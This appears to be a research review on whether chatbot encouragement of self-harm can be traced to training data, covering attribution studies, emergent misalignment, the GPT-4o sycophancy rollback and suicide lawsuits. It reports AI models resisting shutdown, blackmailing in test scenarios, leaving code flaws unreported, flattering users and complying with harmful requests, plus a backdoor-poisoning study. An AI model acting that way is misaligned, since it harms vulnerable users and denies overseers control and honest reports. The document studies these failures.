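If the pattern holds for self-harm, a thread that calls suicide a right would shift a model towards approval more than a news report of the same length that describes a death. Support forums are also full of assertions, but these discourage suicide. Clinical advice is often hedged, so it might offset pro-suicide threads less than its accuracy warrants. This is a long extrapolation from fine-tuning on 100 passages of about 140 characters. The models also preferred the pro-animal answer in 48 of the 50 test questions before fine-tuning, whereas a forum that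 approves of suicide contradicts most of a model's training data.

Text can change a model without stating a moral position. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's documents presented concern for animal welfare as something that successful institutions practise and that leads to better results, without ever telling the reader to care about animals. In a separate comparison, a model trained on such documents scored 55.7% on the compassion test, against 44.8% for one trained on similar documents about urban density. Forum posts that repeatedly describe suicide alongside relief and belonging might likewise make it seem acceptable without arguing for it. The effect on compassion was stronger when the documents linked compassion to AI assistants, though forum posts would rarely make such a link.

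Influence scores may not distinguish well between text that asserts a view and text that describes it. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) studied 125 edits that volunteers made to Wikipedia to add material on animal welfare. For questions about animal welfare, *MAGIC* ranked these edits in all of the top ten places in each of five training runs. The paper concludes that the campaign measurably shapes how models handle the subject, but it compared the edits with random Wikipedia passages on other subjects. The ranking could therefore reflect the edits' subject rather than the views they support. The study also did not retrain a model on Wikipedia without the edits.

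The researchers in the writing-style experiment tried *MAGIC* on their matched passages, which shared a subject and differed in a single feature, but the largest apparent effects changed sign as the dataset grew. They also measured how well fine-tuned models predicted text about animal welfare. Two features seemed to have strong effects until the researchers gave both versions of each passage the same vocabulary. A comparison between a pro-suicide forum and a support forum would probably face both problems, since the forums share so much of their language.

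## Harmful behaviour that comes from post-training data

Post-training can also make a chatbot more willing to help with harmful requests. Researchers traced one such change to particular post-training examples and confirmed the link by retraining the model without them.

### Tracing a harmful habit to preference data

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) comes from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI systems. It examines OLMo 2 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. Ai2 released the model both after supervised fine-tuning and after DPO, the stage that uses preference data, so Xiao and Aranguri could compare the two versions.

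Both versions refused plainly worded harmful requests, but the later one often complied if the user added an instruction about format, such as a 50-word limit. One test request was for a message spreading false information about a competitor. The later version wrote it in 95% of attempts with the word limit and in none without it, while the earlier version always refused.

To find the source of the change, Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 requests on which only the later version complied, and only when there was a formatting instruction. They ran both versions' replies through the earlier model, averaged its internal activations over each reply, and subtracted one average from the other. They then did the same for the accepted and rejected replies in every preference example:

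v = average over the 150 requests of [a(later version's reply) − a(earlier version's reply)]

d(z) = a(accepted reply in z) − a(rejected reply in z)

score(z) = cosine of the angle between v and d(z)

Here a(·) is the averaged activation and z is a training example. A score of 1 would mean that the example favours exactly the change that took place, and −1 would mean that it favours the opposite. Real scores ranged from −0.63 to 0.59. As a check, the researchers added v to the earlier model's activations as it wrote. The model then began to comply with harmful requests, but only those with a formatting instruction.

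The highest-scoring examples were mostly harmful or sexually explicit requests, often with detailed instructions about tone and format. In each, the accepted reply complied and the rejected one refused. Ai2 had built the dataset by having GPT-4o grade replies from a pool of 20 language models. The reply with the highest grade became the accepted one, and one picked at random from the rest became the rejected one. If GPT-4o gave credit for following instructions, it would sometimes have graded a harmful reply that met the word limit higher than a refusal. Many other examples in the dataset rewarded refusal, but the model still became more compliant.

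Xiao and Aranguri removed the 30,000 highest-scoring of 378,000 examples and repeated the DPO stage. On 120 requests from real users, the new model complied 63% less often than one retrained on all the data. Removing the same number of examples chosen by a gradient method, or by a language model that judged toxicity, reduced compliance less. Both alternatives did better than the activation method when the researchers removed only a few thousand examples. Keeping the 30,000 examples and swapping their accepted and rejected labels cut compliance by 78% but slightly lowered mathematics scores.

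The largest reduction, 84%, came from removing every example with a reply from any of the four models whose accepted replies appeared most often among the top 3,000 examples. This probably removed far more data than the first filter. If all 20 models had contributed equally, (16/20) × (15/19), or 63%, of examples would have had no reply from those four, so the researchers would have removed the other 37%, about 139,000 examples. Each way of ranking the examples also produced a different set of four models. Removing examples from some models clearly helped, but the experiment gives little evidence that any particular model was responsible.

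### What made the tracing possible

Ai2 had published the preference data and the model from immediately before and after the change. Scoring all 378,000 examples took about 12 hours on one Nvidia H100 and cost $30. Each test required repeating only the DPO stage. The researchers could also produce the behaviour at will, which gave them a clear contrast between compliant replies and refusals.

An investigator looking for a forum's influence has none of these advantages with a commercial chatbot, and lacks some of them even with an open model. Developers usually scatter a site's pages throughout pretraining, so there are no saved versions of the model from just before and just after it was trained on the forum. Repeating pretraining also costs far more than repeating a short final stage.

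The result establishes a cause for the model's willingness to comply. It provides little evidence about where the model learned to write a deceptive message, since the earlier version could presumably have written one but refused. Willingness and ability may also have different sources in cases of self-harm, such as when a chatbot writes a farewell note on request, but Xiao and Aranguri did not test this.

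### Ordinary-looking data with harmful side effects

A reader could have guessed what the top-ranked OLMo 2 examples would teach a model. Ye and colleagues found that harmful side effects can also come from data whose effects are hard for a reader to foresee. The sets of about 150 dialogues that made a small model recommend self-harm belong to a collection of 6,575 sets covering eight behaviours. According to automated judges, many of these sets were as natural as a real post-training dataset.

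Machine-learning researchers then tried to predict the side effects of 64 of these sets. They chose from the eight behaviours after seeing ten dialogues, and could open all 150. The 21 who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Chance was that high because the sets typically produced several behaviours, and any of them counted as correct.

Ye and colleagues adopted this scoring rule after the study, when they discovered the additional effects. Under the original rule, which accepted only the behaviour each set was meant to produce, participants scored 21%, and guessing would have scored 12.5%. If the 168 predictions are independent, the score under either rule is more than three standard errors above chance, so participants had some ability to predict the behaviour, but not much. Because 67% of the sets made the model resist being shut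 down, someone who gave that answer every time would have scored about 67% under the later rule, slightly more than the experts did.

A frontier language model scored 86% under the wider rule and 57% under the original one. Most of the difference came from that same answer about shutdown.

These results show that a developer who searches the post-training data for text about self-harm and finds none cannot safely conclude that the behaviour came from pretraining. The dialogues in these sets changed how the model behaved without openly demonstrating that behaviour, so a keyword search or a classifier for harmful text could miss them all.

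The study does not show how often such accidents happen. Ye and colleagues optimised the sets to produce the behaviours, while a developer's data contains millions of examples that nobody chose for that purpose. The effects were often modest, and some disappeared when the researchers trained on the same set again. About 72% of the sets also affected all five other models tested, the largest of which had 14 billion parameters. The figure was only 53% for sets whose effects every automated predictor had failed to predict.

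### Characters that pretraining may supply

In *emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues described this in 2025 after training models to write insecure code without telling the user that it was insecure. Later work produced similar effects with wrong medical advice and other harmful material. The reason for the bad behaviour also matters, since the models did not become broadly misaligned when the training prompts said that the insecure code was for educational purposes.

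One explanation is that a model learns many characters during pretraining, because predicting text requires predicting what different kinds of people would write. Training on a set of bad answers might then strengthen a harmful character instead of teaching each harmful response separately. OpenAI researchers found internal features that seemed to represent such characters, including one they called a "toxic persona". Turning the features up made models more misaligned, and turning them down reduced the misalignment but did not remove it completely. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) summarises this work as evidence that fine-tuning may reinforce personas from earlier training.

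If this explanation is right, both stages can cause the same reply. Pretraining would supply a character that approves of self-harm, and post-training would make the chatbot more likely to adopt it. It could then be misleading to attribute a separate share of the harmful replies to each stage, as the following made-up rates per thousand prompts show.

| Pretraining data | Ordinary post-training | Post-training with bad examples |
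|---|---|---|
| Without the forum | 1 | 1 |
| With the forum | 1 | 5 |

Removing either the forum or the bad post-training examples would cut the rate of harmful replies from 5 to 1. It would therefore be correct to attribute 80% of the harmful replies to the forum and also 80% to the post-training data. These figures add up to 160% because each cause has an effect only when the other is present.

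The persona studies do not link the toxic persona to forums that promote self-harm. A model could also learn it from cruel characters in fiction or hostile people on ordinary websites. A pro-suicide forum may teach a model a different kind of character, since its members often write warmly to one another. A model that adopted such a character could be gentle and agreeable while approving of a user's plan to die, so a feature for cruelty or hostility might not detect it.

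### Which bad examples matter most

Paulo and colleagues tested whether harmful examples contribute equally to emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice, then asked it 44 questions, many of them unrelated to work. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 9, and answers scoring below 3 counted as misaligned. Fine-tuning raised the share of misaligned answers from under 5% to about 45%.

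The researchers estimated each example's influence with EK-FAC, the gradient method with a curvature correction, and retrained the model without a fifth of the data. They trained 12 models for each condition, so chance differences between training runs matter less here than in most removal experiments.

| Fifth of the data removed | Share of misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Chosen at random | Almost unchanged |
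| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |

The scores therefore identified some of the examples that affected the rate. WildGuard, a safety classifier, was worse at identifying them. Removing the examples it rated most harmful made no significant difference, and removing those it rated least harmful raised the rate only to about 47%. How harmful a piece of advice looks therefore only partly predicts how much harm it does in training.

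But even the best filter left most of the misalignment in place. Training on a random 5% of the examples produced slightly more misalignment than training on the full set. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful text could therefore fail completely, at least when no other training data dilutes what remains. A developer who removed one pro-suicide forum but left similar threads on other sites could have the same problem.

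The study also partly addresses the problem of finding a good contrast between harmful and harmless replies. Paulo and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and weighted each answer's gradient by the difference between its score and the average for that question. If nine answers score 8 and one scores 2, the average is 7.4, so each good answer gets a weight of 0.6 and the bad one gets −5.4. The weights add up to zero, so anything all ten answers share, such as being in English, tends to cancel out.

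This approach works only if the model misbehaves fairly often. If a chatbot encourages self-harm once in a thousand replies, ten samples have only about a 1% chance of including such a reply. Investigators could write such replies themselves, but the scores would then apply to text the chatbot had not produced.

Scores from one model also do not reliably apply to another. Rankings from different training runs of the same model had correlations between 0.75 and 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly between 0.3 and 0.6 for car advice, and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. Filtering the OLMo data with another model's scores generally worked less well than using OLMo's own. The researchers also could not explain what made an example influential. Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to score higher, but selecting examples by such properties changed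 the model less than selecting them by influence.

### Scoring data against a trait

Another approach uses a direction inside the model that represents the trait as the query, in place of the harmful replies. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Concept Influence* because ordinary influence scores often favour documents that share incidental details with the query. In their example, a fine-tuned model encouraged violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. The ordinary scores picked out themes such as legal terms, tax relief and food, while the new scores picked out criminality, historical oppression and conspiracy theories.

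Let a(x) be the model's activations on a text x, and v the direction for a trait. The strength of the trait is f(x) = v · a(x), and the influence of a training document z on it is

I(z) = −∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

This differs from a standard influence function mainly in its first term, which measures how the trait changes with the parameters, instead of how the loss on one reply does. The minus sign is there because training moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss on z.

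Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned two models, of seven and eight billion parameters, on four datasets. Half of each dataset was ordinary, and the other half contained misaligned opinions, wrong medical advice, insecure code or mathematical mistakes. They ranked the examples by score, removed those with the highest or lowest scores and retrained the models. Concept Influence separated the two halves better than standard influence functions, and removing the examples it scored highest reduced the traits the researchers studied, "evil" and sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery).

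They also tried a faster score, v · a(z), which only measures how strongly the trait appears in a document. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, while Concept Influence took 1,170. At those speeds, scoring a billion documents on the same hardware would take about 1.8 years with the faster score and 37 years with Concept Influence. Web pages are often longer than fine-tuning examples, so the actual times could be higher. Developers could divide either job among many machines.

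The low-compute score worked when the bad examples resembled the behaviour under test, but sometimes failed otherwise. It could not always pick out the mathematical mistakes that had made a model "evil", because such mistakes do not resemble evil behaviour. It also does not estimate what would happen if the document were missing from training.

The method also worked on OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations. Fine-tuning on all the English examples raised a model's score on a conversation test from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% ranked safest by the low-compute score gave the same conversation score and an "evil" score of 0.8. Because this removed 95% of the data, the result is stronger evidence that the method can select good examples than that it can identify the ones responsible for the harm.

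To apply the method to self-harm, researchers would need a direction that captures approval of self-harm but not general warmth or talk of suicide. They could build one from pairs of replies that are equally kind but give opposite advice. If the direction also captured kindness, support forums would score highly just for their kind replies.

### When removing the examples does not remove the behaviour

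Most of these experiments used fine-tuning data with a large share of deliberately bad examples. Such narrow training can leave unusually clear traces in a model's activations, and mixing in ordinary pretraining text can remove most of them. Methods that succeed on planted examples may therefore do much worse on realistic data.

In 2026, researchers fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 on about 25,000 examples and examined several behaviours that appeared, including refusing requests, presenting both sides of an argument and telling distressed users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples with several attribution methods and a language-model judge, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained the model. For every behaviour except refusal, this generally reduced the behaviour no more than removing the same number of examples at random did.

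The methods were better at finding planted advice than the sources of ordinary chatbot habits. In a separate test, the researchers mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary dialogues, which made 18.7% of the model's answers misaligned. Removing 6,000 examples cut this rate to 13.9% when they were chosen at random, 12.2% when they were chosen by EK-FAC, and zero when they were chosen by the language-model judge.

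Training only on coding problems, or only on reasoning problems, also produced many of the habits. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning shifts the model into a general assistant character that it had already learned, partly because the last part of its pretraining included assistant-like text. They trained on a small sample of the fine-tuning data and changed only a few added parameters, so full-scale training could give different results. Still, telling someone that their feelings are valid is fairly close to the subject of self-harm, and even this habit did not come from a set of examples that could be removed.

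Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) compared finished Gemini models with versions that had gone through only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The two behaved very similarly on a range of safety tests, so reinforcement learning apparently contributed little to the behaviour tested. The comparison does not separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning, and the researchers caution against applying the result to other developers' models.

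Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (2026) tested how much three traits depend on the replies used in fine-tuning. The traits were date confusion, in which the model doubts that the year is really 2026, willingness to blackmail someone in an artificial test scenario, and expressing negative emotion after repeated criticism. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's training data, paired with replies from different models. Date confusion and blackmail persisted when the replies came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely disappeared with the replies published for OLMo 3. Since the pretrained model and the prompts were the same, the replies must have made the difference. Negative emotion depended much less on which model had written the replies.

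Date confusion was especially relevant to 734 of the prompts, those for which at least one of the two replies mentioned a date.

| Replies to the 734 date prompts | Replies to all other prompts | Date confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | OLMo 3 data | Present |
| OLMo 3 data | Gemini | Largely absent |
| None (prompts removed) | Gemini | Present |

Replacing the replies to 7% of the prompts with OLMo 3 replies changed the trait, but removing those prompts had almost no effect. Google DeepMind suggests that after the removal, the model learned related habits from the remaining Gemini replies, whereas the OLMo 3 replies gave it examples of another way to behave.

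For a forum F, this suggests measuring a second quantity alongside the removal effect. Let G be a set of better replies to similar messages, and r(D), as before, the rate of harmful replies after training on the data D:

replacement effect = r(D) − r(D with F replaced by G)

The removal effect could be near zero while the replacement effect is large. Replacing threads from a pro-suicide forum with threads in which people urge the writer to wait might make a chatbot much safer, even if deleting the forum would not. But a large replacement effect would not show that the forum caused harm, because the improvement could come entirely from adding G. To find out, researchers would need to train another model on D with G added and F left in. If that model improved just as much, the forum's presence would make little difference.

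### Feedback and training data in commercial chatbots

Post-training can also cause unwanted behaviour without any document that states or demonstrates it. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company began a full rollback on 28 April.

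OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. It believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Reinforcement learning favours the replies with the highest total reward, and a simple version of that total is

R = w × main score + (1 − w) × user feedback

Suppose a reply that agrees with an impulsive plan gets 0.4 on the main score and 0.9 from users, while a reply that questions the plan gets 0.7 and 0.5. If the main score has a weight of w = 0.8, the questioning reply scores higher overall, 0.66 to 0.50, but at w = 0.5 the agreeable reply scores higher, 0.65 to 0.60. Changing the weight alone can therefore reverse which reply the model learns to prefer.

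Searching a web corpus could not find this cause. Training data attribution, at least the kind that rates individual documents, is also poorly suited to finding it, because the developer changed how scores were combined in post-training.

OpenAI's account is limited evidence because the company called it an "early assessment" and did not report retraining the model without each change in turn. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, so the problem may have come from the combination. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), OpenAI more generally blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI does not say in either account that the update made ChatGPT encourage self-harm. The update was available for only a few days, so it probably accounts for few of the harmful GPT-4o conversations in the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied.

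OpenAI's tests did not catch the change. Its evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy before release. A developer could similarly miss a small rise in self-harm encouragement. It could then compare the versions from immediately before and after the change only if it had kept them.

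Ye and colleagues describe a more specific dataset, on business skills, that looked ordinary but made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest, as Anthropic found after release. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* (2026) reports that this part of the training also covered how to deal with adversarial agents, and that Anthropic left it out of the next version, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that the model is markedly more honest when it carries out tasks on its own. For example, it is much less likely to leave flaws in its code unreported.

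The improvement is consistent with Anthropic's diagnosis, but the comparison between the two releases is not a controlled removal experiment, because Opus 4.8 was also more capable and may have differed in many other parts of its training. Anthropic may have run better-controlled comparisons internally.

Leaving out the data may also have had a drawback. Before Anthropic applied additional safeguards, Opus 4.8 was less robust than Opus 4.7 against some attacks that hide instructions in the material an AI system reads. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), suspects this happened because Anthropic had removed the training on adversarial agents. He also quotes Anthropic's finding that the new model was slightly less reliable at recognising coded or indirect references to suicide and self-harm. That decline may have nothing to do with the business data, since the two versions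 differ in other ways.

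## What can be shown about closed chatbots

Outsiders can't repeat the OLMo experiments on ChatGPT, Gemini or Character.AI, because their developers publish neither the training corpora nor earlier versions of the models. Lawsuits over suicides could force the companies to make some of this material public, but so far the plaintiffs have mostly blamed product design and made only general claims about training data.

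### What Garcia alleged about training data

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app on which users talk to fictional characters, and Google had licensed its model. Garcia alleges in her complaint, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2024), that her son talked for months with characters named after figures from *Game of Thrones*, and that one of them kept bringing up suicide after he had mentioned it and dismissed his doubts about a plan.

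In the complaint, Garcia's lawyers do blame toxic training data. Under the heading "Garbage In, Garbage Out", they argue that a model trained on bad text will produce bad text. They allege that the defendants used datasets known for toxic conversations and sexually explicit material, and later call the dataset "rife with hypersexualized, sexual exploitation, and self-harm material". They also allege that Character.AI trained its model on minors' conversations with the app, including abusive ones, and that the model therefore learned from its own harmful replies.

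None of these passages contains the name of a forum or any evidence about Character.AI's training data. The articles the lawyers cite are about a collection of pirated books, a set of images and how large technology companies gather data.

The changes Garcia wanted also have little to do with training data. The complaint's two lists of safer designs include warnings, age limits, parental controls and characters that seem less human. Neither list mentions filtering the pretraining corpus, although the lawyers say elsewhere that developers can greatly reduce toxic output by choosing their data carefully. The lawyers asked for records of where training data came from, but only for data collected from users under 18. Those records would not show whether the model had learned from a web forum.

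The lawyers write more about other causes, including human-like speech, missing warnings and a tendency to agree with users that comes from training for helpfulness. In her testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) similarly blamed human-like mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, long conversations and a memory that built up a psychiatric profile of each child.

Pretraining is a more plausible source for Character.AI's responses than for ChatGPT's, because Character.AI may have done little post-training to suppress what its model had learned from the web. The complaint quotes Noam Shazeer, one of the company's founders, as saying in 2022 that it was presenting language models "in a very raw form". But the published exchanges are romantic role-play, which the model could have learned from fan fiction at least as easily as from a pro-suicide forum.

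### How the case ended

The defendants asked the court to dismiss Garcia's amended complaint, arguing mainly that the First Amendment barred her claims and that Character.AI was not a product under product liability law. On 21 May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of the case to continue (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, 2025). A judge must treat the plaintiff's factual claims as true at that stage, so the court did not decide what caused the death or what was in the training data.

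The only claim to fail was intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Law firm Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* notes that the design-defect claim survived the argument that the chatbot was software, not a tangible good. Another firm, Winston & Strawn, explains that Google could be liable as a component manufacturer because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app's development.

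Google replied that it was entirely separate from Character.AI and had not created, designed or managed any part of the app. In a statement quoted by Futurism, Character.AI pointed to recent safety updates and said the court was not yet ready to rule on all of its arguments. *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from the plaintiff's lawyers at Tech Justice Law, gives a broader reading of the order, saying the judge concluded that chatbot outputs lack the human intent needed to count as speech.

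No court tested the claim about training data, because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the proceedings. ABC 17 News reported that the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available. Character.AI had stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats before the settlement.

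### The cases against OpenAI and Google

Most of the cases open in late 2026 concern ChatGPT. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), a local news report from 1 December, counts 33 coordinated suits in California. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) describes 13 complaints filed on 13 and 14 October, eight of them by state attorneys general. Florida had sued in June.

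The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were not. They also allege that sycophancy and imitation of human emotion make users dependent. Private plaintiffs name different causes. A man with bipolar disorder blames missing safeguards for replies that encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports that a mother alleged in June 2026 that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's suicide. Washenko (2026) apparently covers the same suit in *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI*, but describes the claim as being that the chatbot did too little to prevent a death.

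OpenAI has disputed that its chatbot caused the deaths. In November 2025 it responded to a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT. The company argued that he had misused the product in breach of its terms, and that ChatGPT had told him more than 100 times to seek help. These arguments concern whether ChatGPT's replies led to his death, not where it learned to write them.

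Searching a corpus for words that match a chatbot conversation could be misleading, as one of the newer cases illustrates. Charbel Habib is suing over the death of his 15-year-old son, Mathias, who had discussed philosophy with ChatGPT. Habib told KQED that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026). A search for those words would turn up writing about Aristotle, and it is unclear from the count whether Mathias or the chatbot introduced them.

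The main recent Gemini case concerns a planned suicide, not a death. The parents of a 13-year-old girl allege that Gemini, which she used on a school laptop, diagnosed her with severe disorders, helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress. The parents also allege that Google's executives knew the model was dangerous but released it to keep up with competitors. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a summary by the family's lawyers, lists claims including defective design, failure to warn and negligence. The case reached a federal court in California on 4 November, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*.

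### Testing whether a text was in the training data

Without access to the corpus, an outsider could try membership inference, which means testing from a model's outputs whether a given text was in its training data. The simplest test uses the loss. Models tend to predict text better if they have trained on it, so a low loss is a sign of membership. But models also predict clichés well, whether or not they have seen the particular page. Stronger tests allow for this by training reference models with and without the text:

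score(x) = p(loss on x, if x was in the data) / p(loss on x, if x was not)

Researchers usually report accuracy as AUC, the probability that a random training text scores higher than a random text from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

These tests work poorly on pretraining data. In 2024, Duan and colleagues tested several methods on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters, and found that most barely beat guessing. Each text has little effect when a model trains on it about once among billions of others. In 2025, Hayes and colleagues tried the stronger kind of test, using many reference models of up to one billion parameters, and its AUC stayed below 0.7 in realistic conditions. Nobody outside the company that makes a commercial chatbot could train such reference models for it.

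Even a test with few false positives can be unreliable for a single page. Suppose a test flags 5% of training texts and 1% of other texts, and 100 of 1,000 candidate pages were in the training data. The test would flag about five of those 100 pages and nine of the other 900, so nearly two-thirds of its flags would be wrong.

Dataset inference works better because it combines weak evidence from many pages. The investigator compares a suspect collection with similar text that the developer could not have used. If the average scores differ by 0.05 standard deviations, the AUC for single pages is about 0.51. With 10,000 independent pages in each collection, however, the standard error of the difference is √(2/10,000), or about 0.014 standard deviations, so the gap is 3.5 standard errors. In 2024, Maini and colleagues tested this approach on Pythia and correctly separated training text from held-out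 text across many parts of the corpus, with no false positives.

The method requires similar text that the model was not trained on. An author might have unpublished drafts, but forum threads known to be outside the training data are usually newer, so they mention different events and use different slang. A model might predict the older threads better only because they resemble other text from the same years. Das, Zhang and Tramèr found in 2024 that this problem had affected many published tests of membership inference. Simple classifiers with no access to the model could separate the training texts from the others better than the tests could.

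Zhang and colleagues argued that such tests can't prove that a model trained on someone's data, because nobody knows the tests' false-positive rate. Suppose a test flags 500 of a forum's 10,000 pages. If the false-positive rate is 1%, a model that had never seen the forum would produce only about 100 flags, so 500 would be strong evidence that the model trained on it. But if the rate for this kind of writing is 5%, a model that had never seen the forum would also produce about 500. Measuring the rate requires an otherwise identical model trained without the forum, and an investigator who had that model could measure the removal effect directly.

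Tracing is harder in practice with closed chatbots because most don't show the probability the model assigns to user-supplied text, and post-training changes those probabilities anyway.

### What an audit of propaganda sites could show

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) shows what an investigator can test with a public archive and an open model. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, searched Common Crawl for state propaganda. It then gave the openings of known articles to the base version of Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B and checked whether the model continued them word for word.

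| Material | In Common Crawl | Result with Llama |
|---|---|---|
| English-language Pravda site | About 40,000 pages by November 2025 | Not testable, since most pages are newer than the model's data |
| One article by the Russian broadcaster RT | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Reproduced almost word for word |
| "Reliable Russian News" | Nearly 10,000 pages | Not reproduced |
| Sites in the pro-China network Glassbridge | Pages archived, but no article text in those checked | Not reproduced |
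| Press releases on Glassbridge sites | Text archived | Some reproduced almost word for word |

The Glassbridge sites load their articles with scripts that Common Crawl's software does not run, so the archive contains only empty pages from them. Counting archived addresses would therefore overstate how much of the sites' text a model could have been trained on. An investigator could make the same mistake with a forum that shows its threads only to logged-in members.

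The RT result is good evidence that the model had trained on the article or close copies of it. It is weaker evidence that the text came from RT's own site through Common Crawl, because other sites may have republished it. The failure with "Reliable Russian News" is harder to interpret, because models can reproduce only a small part of their training text. Meta may have trained the model on those pages without the model memorising them. The DFRLab takes the failure as showing that archiving a page does not guarantee that a model trains on it. That is true in general, since developers filter the archive, but this test doesn't establish it.

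The audit also did not measure any effect on behaviour. A model that can finish a propaganda article after seeing its first sentence might still reject the article's claims when a user asks about them. The DFRLab predicts that the Pravda pages will almost certainly skew future models, citing a 2025 study in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise models with up to 13 billion parameters. That study is a reason not to dismiss a forum because its share of a corpus is tiny. But its documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a rare trigger phrase, a much more distinctive pattern than approval of suicide.

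An outsider could establish even less about a closed chatbot's link to a pro-suicide forum. The archive could show that the forum's pages were available to a developer. The completion test needs a base model, and ordinary forum threads are less likely than news articles to appear in many copies, so a failure to reproduce a thread would be weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it. If a chatbot did repeat a forum page, the investigator would also have to check whether it had found the page through web search during the conversation. The DFRLab treats retrieval through web search as a separate problem, which a developer can fix by blocking the site.

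### What disclosure laws would reveal

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In the European Commission's template, from July 2025, developers list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the EU market before August 2025, such as GPT-4o.

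The list could reveal a single forum. Most websites are small, so a forum with 10,000 pages could easily be in the top 10% of a large developer's list, though probably not among a small company's 1,000 domains. But the list need not show how many pages came from each site or which pages survived filtering, and a Reddit community would appear only as part of Reddit. If the forum's pages came through Common Crawl, the developer apparently needs to name only Common Crawl.

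California's law on training data, in force since January 2026, requires developers to post only a high-level summary of their datasets. The summary must cover the datasets' sources or owners, the approximate amount and type of data, when the developers collected it, and whether it includes personal or copyrighted material. Developers don't have to list websites, so one could probably comply by describing a forum's text as part of its data from the public web.

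### "But for" causation and the removal effect

Even a complete list of the websites in a chatbot's pretraining data would show only which sites were included, but a court has to decide what caused the harm. A defendant's conduct is a "but for" cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The removal effect describes the overall rate of harmful replies rather than the particular replies to one person at issue in a lawsuit.

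Courts face the same problem with toxic substances. In a civil case, the plaintiff usually has to show that something was more likely than not a cause, and some US courts therefore ask whether exposure more than doubled the risk. The equivalent calculation for a forum is

probability that the forum caused a given reply ≈ [r(D) − r(D without F)] / r(D)

where r is again the rate of harmful replies. If removing the forum lowers the rate from 4 to 3 per thousand, the probability is 25%, which is too low. If the rate falls to 1.5, the probability is 62.5%. For a forum to pass this test, removing it would have to cut the rate by more than half, which seems unlikely for a few thousandths of one percent of a corpus.

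Retraining without the forum can create new harmful replies as well as prevent old ones, just as Sindlinger and colleagues' filtered model gained some facts while losing others. The formula doesn't account for these new replies. If removing the forum prevented three of the four harmful replies per thousand but caused two new ones, the rate would fall only from 4 to 3. The 25% drop is therefore a minimum for the share of the original replies that depended on the forum, which in this example is 75%.

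Experts with both models could get closer to the individual case by replaying the actual conversation. Suppose they gave each model the transcript up to the disputed message 1,000 times, and the full model wrote an encouraging reply 300 times and the model trained without the forum 60 times. By the same formula, the probability would be 80%. They would still need to train several models of each kind. The replay would also start from a transcript that the full model had helped to shape, and a model trained without the forum might never have led the user to that point.

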